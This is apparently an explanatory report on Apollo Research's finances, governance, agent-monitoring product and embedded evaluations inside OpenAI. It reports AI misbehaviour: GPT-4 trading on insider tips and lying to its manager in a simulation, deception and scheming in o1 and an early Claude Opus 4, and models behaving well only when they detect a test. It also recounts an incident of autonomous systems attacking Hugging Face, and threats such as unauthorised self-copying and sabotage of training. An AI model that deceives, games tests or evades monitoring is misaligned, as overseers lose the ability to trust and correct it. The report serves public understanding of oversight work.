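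Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company bought that property from the nonprofit at the assessed value. A US charity generally cannot hand its assets to private owners for less than they are worth, so some arrangement of this kind was necessary. Apollo did not name the firm, publish the price or specify what the company had bought, so outsiders cannot judge whether the price was fair. It had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but intended to spend the remaining money on the nonprofit's mission, for example by supporting research on evaluations and scheming.

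The venture capital firm 50Y led the company's seed round, its first sale of shares to investors. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. Apollo reported that investors had offered more than it wanted to raise, but did not disclose how much it raised or what share of the company it sold.

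Philanthropic funding continued after Apollo became a company. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, to "Apollo Research PBC" for work on scheming and governance. At Apollo's 2023 costs, the total would pay for one or two researchers for a year.

### Watcher and the case for selling safety

Apollo raised the seed money to build products, beginning with Watcher, which monitors coding agents. These are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. An agent might leak a password, for example, or change files it had no permission to touch. A company's security team sets firm limits on what its agents may do, and its engineers adjust the rest. One part of Watcher follows the agents as they work and can block an action or steer an agent back to its task. Another keeps a record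 of past work so that staff can find out what went wrong.

The monitoring team has a research group and a product group. The researchers develop monitors, the product group deploys them, and the researchers use what the team learns from customers. Apollo plans to publish its findings so that the leading AI companies can improve their own monitoring. In an August 2026 job advertisement, Apollo said Watcher was already checking billions of tokens (short pieces of text) a month for growing companies and large businesses. Apollo has not published sales figures.

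A successful product can pay for more staff than Apollo's donors ever did, without Apollo having to apply for funding each year. It also lets Apollo observe agents doing real tasks, such as working on a customer's code. This matters because models increasingly recognize artificial tests. If scheming appears in ordinary use, a company that monitors many agents is more likely to notice it than one that only builds test scenarios.

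The second argument is currently stronger than the first. Without sales figures, nobody outside Apollo can tell whether Watcher covers its own costs, let alone pays for research. Apollo can learn from customers even if Watcher makes no profit, provided they are willing to share what their agents do.

The main objection is one the founders themselves raised in 2023, when they warned about the incentives of selling audits and tools for profit. Watcher creates a somewhat different problem from the one they had in mind, because most of its potential customers are not the companies whose models Apollo evaluates.

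One risk is that commercial work will draw Apollo away from research. Customers have a more immediate reason to pay for a tool that stops agents from leaking passwords than for research into whether a model two generations from now will have hidden goals. A company short of engineers may keep choosing product work, even if nobody ever decides to abandon the research. Apollo's answer is to build only tools that it expects to remain useful for much more capable systems, and to keep the product team separate from the research. In May 2026, it was hiring for both research and monitoring, which is reassuring but covers only the first few months after the conversion.

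Apollo might also sell to companies it evaluates. It said in January that it would first offer its product to companies at the frontier of "AI agent development or usage", and the leading AI companies are among the most important developers of agents. An evaluator that hopes to sell software to a company has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out investments from organizations Apollo evaluates but does not mention selling products to them.

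### The mission seats

Apollo's main safeguard against these pressures is the "mission seat" on its board of directors. Whoever holds a mission seat must be independent of the company and its funders, and has a mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. This goes further than a typical PBC law, which requires directors to balance interests. The board had three seats in January 2026, and Apollo designated the third as a mission seat. If the board grows to six, the sixth will be one as well.

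The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been one of Apollo's three official advisers, with Owain Evans and Tom McGrath, since at least April 2024. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had worked on forecasting the future of AI at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit that publishes forecasts about advanced AI.

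That history makes Kokotajlo a credible choice of director. He has already left one AI company over its conduct and might well leave another, and a public resignation would damage Apollo, whose business depends on trust. As a former adviser, he also knows Apollo's research well enough to notice if its priorities change.

Kokotajlo is less clearly independent of Apollo's funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give $1,305,000 to the AI Futures Project in the same 2026 round that included Apollo. Calling Kokotajlo "independent" therefore cannot mean that he and Apollo have no funders in common. But Tallinn is a donor to Apollo and is not among the investors it named, so the shared funding gives Kokotajlo no obvious reason to favor profit.

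The bigger weakness is that mission directors are a minority of the board. One on a board of three loses whenever the other two agree, and two on a board of six would still have only a third of the votes. Unless the company's rules give them a veto, which Apollo has not announced, mission directors can argue, warn and resign, but they cannot stop the other directors from putting revenue first. Of the three current directors, the July 2026 team page names only Kokotajlo.

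A board also sees only some of the decisions that matter. It would probably discuss a sale of the company or a large contract with an AI developer, but it is much less likely to discuss whether an engineer spends the month on a customer's request or on a test for scheming. The kind of drift described above would happen through many choices like that. A mission director could ask for regular figures on how Apollo divides its staff and money between research and products, but Apollo has not said whether Kokotajlo receives them.

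In January, Apollo said it was working on further governance mechanisms. It has not yet explained who appoints the mission directors or who can remove them. If the shareholders or the other directors can replace a mission director who keeps objecting, the seat does little to protect the mission.

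## How does Apollo work with governments and AI companies, and how independent is it?

A mission director can object if investors or customers pull Apollo away from safety work. But Apollo also depends on AI companies for access to their models, and its board cannot change that. Governments have listened to Apollo and given it at least one contract, but they have not given it a legal right to that access.

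### Work for governments

Apollo's first widely noticed result was a demonstration at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 played a stock trader at a simulated company that needed better results. It received a tip about an unannounced merger and traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. According to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, GPT-4 did this consistently and kept up the deception when asked directly about insider trading.

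Apollo's demonstration showed that a model could deceive its users without being told to lie. It did not show how often a model would do so in ordinary work, because Apollo had designed the pressure the model was under. The deception was also a milder failure than deceptive alignment, because the model acted to help the company. Apollo reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, cited the demonstration in a statement for a US Senate forum, and that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, referred to it in a speech.

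Apollo's closest government tie was with the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI. AISI paid Apollo under contract to help build evaluations for deceptive abilities. Apollo's first-year update did not include the contract's value or dates. Apollo first built its own software for running evaluations and later adopted Inspect, AISI's free software for the same purpose.

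Apollo's membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium meant much less. More than 200 organizations joined, including the leading AI companies, so membership shows that Apollo was part of the discussion, but not that the US government relied on its work. Apollo was also invited to the 2023 summit and took part in a meeting of safety institutes from several countries in November 2024, but invitations are even weaker evidence.

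Apollo still described a growing partnership with the British institute in December 2024. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The evidence for Apollo's ties to both institutes predates these changes, so it does not show whether the ties continue. The British institute also runs its own alignment tests now, so it has less reason to pay someone else for them.

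The governance team's other work is mostly advice. By May 2024 it had answered requests for information from American and Singaporean agencies and a United Nations advisory body, and had met congressional staff in Washington. It later contributed to discussions of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It also published reports on loss of control and on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models before or instead of releasing them. In September 2026 Hobbhahn testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI.

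### Whose models Apollo tests

Apollo's work with AI companies began with smaller jobs. By May 2024, it had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's fine-tuning service before launch and advised an unnamed AI company on the deceptive alignment part of its safety policy. Apollo's main service then became pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release.

On 7 September 2026, Apollo Research listed 16 published assessments, some covering two models.

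| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026, to 7 September | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 1 |

The list's only Anthropic entry for 2026 is Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo declined to assess formally, so Apollo's last completed assessment of an Anthropic model on the list is from September 2025. In December 2024, Apollo also reported partnerships with Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft, but the list has no entries for these companies.

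Three-quarters of the list is about OpenAI, partly because OpenAI releases models often. The list can't be used to estimate OpenAI's share of Apollo's income, because it doesn't show which assessments were paid for, how much work each took, or what Apollo did for companies privately.

Apollo's dependence on OpenAI for access is easier to establish. Apollo's studies of training against scheming and of reward-seeking both used OpenAI models, and the reward-seeking study needed saved versions of o3 that only OpenAI had. If OpenAI withdrew, Apollo could still test other companies' models and study open ones, but it would lose most of its evidence about how leading models change during training.

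Apollo has published unwelcome results despite this dependence. It reported that o1 was capable of scheming, and that an early version of Claude Opus 4 used strategic deception more than any model it had previously studied. These cases are reassuring but not conclusive, because outsiders cannot see whether Apollo softened other findings or chose not to pursue a question.

### Why testing the finished model was not enough

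In a typical pre-deployment test, a company gives outsiders a nearly finished model for a short time. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has let outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the topics they tested included scheming and attempts to undermine oversight.

Apollo came to think that this happened too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

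- A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for example by running copies of itself without permission or sabotaging the training of its successor.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Testing the model cannot reveal this.
- A model that recognizes a test may behave well only for the test.

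Apollo's example was an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argued that no test of the final version could have caught it.

Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* recommends white-box access as a remedy for the third problem, as Apollo's founders did in 2023. The obstacle is the tools for using that access, since Apollo's own probes for detecting deception were too unreliable to use alone.

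Apollo has also proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders would study how a company trained a model as well as the finished model. They would compare saved versions, read the tasks the model trained on and check what its graders rewarded. Suppose a model stops lying in tests halfway through training. An evaluator who sees the whole run, not just the final version, could check whether the lying stopped when training began to reward honesty or when the model began to write about being tested. This would rule out some explanations for the change, though it would not prove what the model's goals are.

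### The pilot inside OpenAI

AI companies became more willing to give outside evaluators access in September 2026. After Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI said outside groups could assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI named no partners and set no terms of access.

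Apollo welcomed the pledges but was wary of how the companies would carry them out. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three ways embedded evaluations could fail: evaluators might lack access, have too few resources, or produce findings that have little influence on a company's decisions.

The terms came on 16 November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They would investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them or their successors. Apollo had set out four claims in October that it thought a developer must be able to make, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for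 scheming propensities* (2026), and the pilot was to test versions of them:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

The claims compensate for one another's weaknesses. A model may pass every test because it recognizes that it is being tested, so evaluators also look at its training and its real work. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a company that cannot detect subversive reasoning has little basis for saying that no model has attempted subversion.

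*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both sides and contains much of what is public about the terms. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and saved versions, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data and test results. It also promised records of changes to training, its monitoring systems and the behavior they had flagged, computing power, and conversations with researchers. That is much more than Apollo would get in an ordinary pre-deployment test. However, because OpenAI promised only selected models and versions, it could leave out the one an evaluator most needs to see.

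The promised access does not explicitly include a model's activations. OpenAI gave the job of analyzing model internals to Goodfire, where Sharkey and Bushnaq now work.

Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes it harder for employees to raise concerns with the evaluators privately.

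Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, so readers may get a conclusion without the evidence for it. OpenAI cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavorable.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistaken remark published as fact, but it also lets the company veto anything that exists only in people's memories, such as a spoken warning that nobody wrote down.

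Apollo's main protection is the right to explain these limits publicly. It can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, describe how a redaction affects its conclusions, and list the questions it could not assess. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the agreement.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the pilot was good news because OpenAI did it voluntarily and the assessors were credible, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling other commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

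Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. That is a serious gap in checking a company's procedures, because a written policy does not show whether people follow it. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

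The critics are right about the wording of the pledge, because an employee does not need clearance to talk to most colleagues. Transluce, one of the other assessors, agrees. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

Within three weeks Apollo was complaining too. Meinke, by then its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was disappointed at what looked to him like an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

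The dispute is largely about what "initial" meant. OpenAI had always described a two-stage assessment, and the first of Apollo's reports was to be about training. Starting with a narrow part of training could fit that plan if the rest followed, but Meinke complained that OpenAI was treating that part as the whole assessment. If so, Apollo could say something about the first claim, for part of one model's training, and almost nothing about the other three. The talks were continuing as of 5 December, so it was too early to know how much access Apollo would eventually get.

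Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo quoted by Faisal that Apollo had less access than OpenAI had announced and that this access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

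### How independent this leaves Apollo

The complaint is good evidence that Apollo will publicly criticize its most important partner while it still wants something from that partner. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing OpenAI would have published a report with little detail and not complained. But if OpenAI shows Apollo only one part of one training run, Apollo can disclose that limit and readers still won't know whether the models are safe. Chen's reply also suggests that Apollo may lose access by speaking out, since OpenAI decides what it sees next.

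OpenAI also has something to lose if Apollo stops working with it and explains why. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against government-led oversight partly on the ground that the industry can host outside evaluators. Apollo's departure would make that argument much harder to make. This gives Apollo some bargaining power, though it could use that threat only once.

Apollo's November 2025 conflict-of-interest rules ban investment from organizations it evaluates, which is a real safeguard. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of the assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Even with the ban, Apollo still needs access from the organizations it evaluates.

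People also move between the two organizations. Balesni, one of Apollo's founding members, went to OpenAI to work on alignment evaluations. Such moves can help, because a former evaluator knows what outsiders need to see. The prospect of moving can also make staff reluctant to offend a possible employer, particularly one that pays far more. OpenAI's rules for the pilot include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which are usually required waits before someone moves between an evaluator and a company it evaluates.

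OpenAI later fired Balesni and two colleagues. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's safety oversight bodies that the firings had left their former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts as they had before. The three are in a dispute with their former employer, but if their account is accurate, Apollo's evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff, even in conversations the company has approved.
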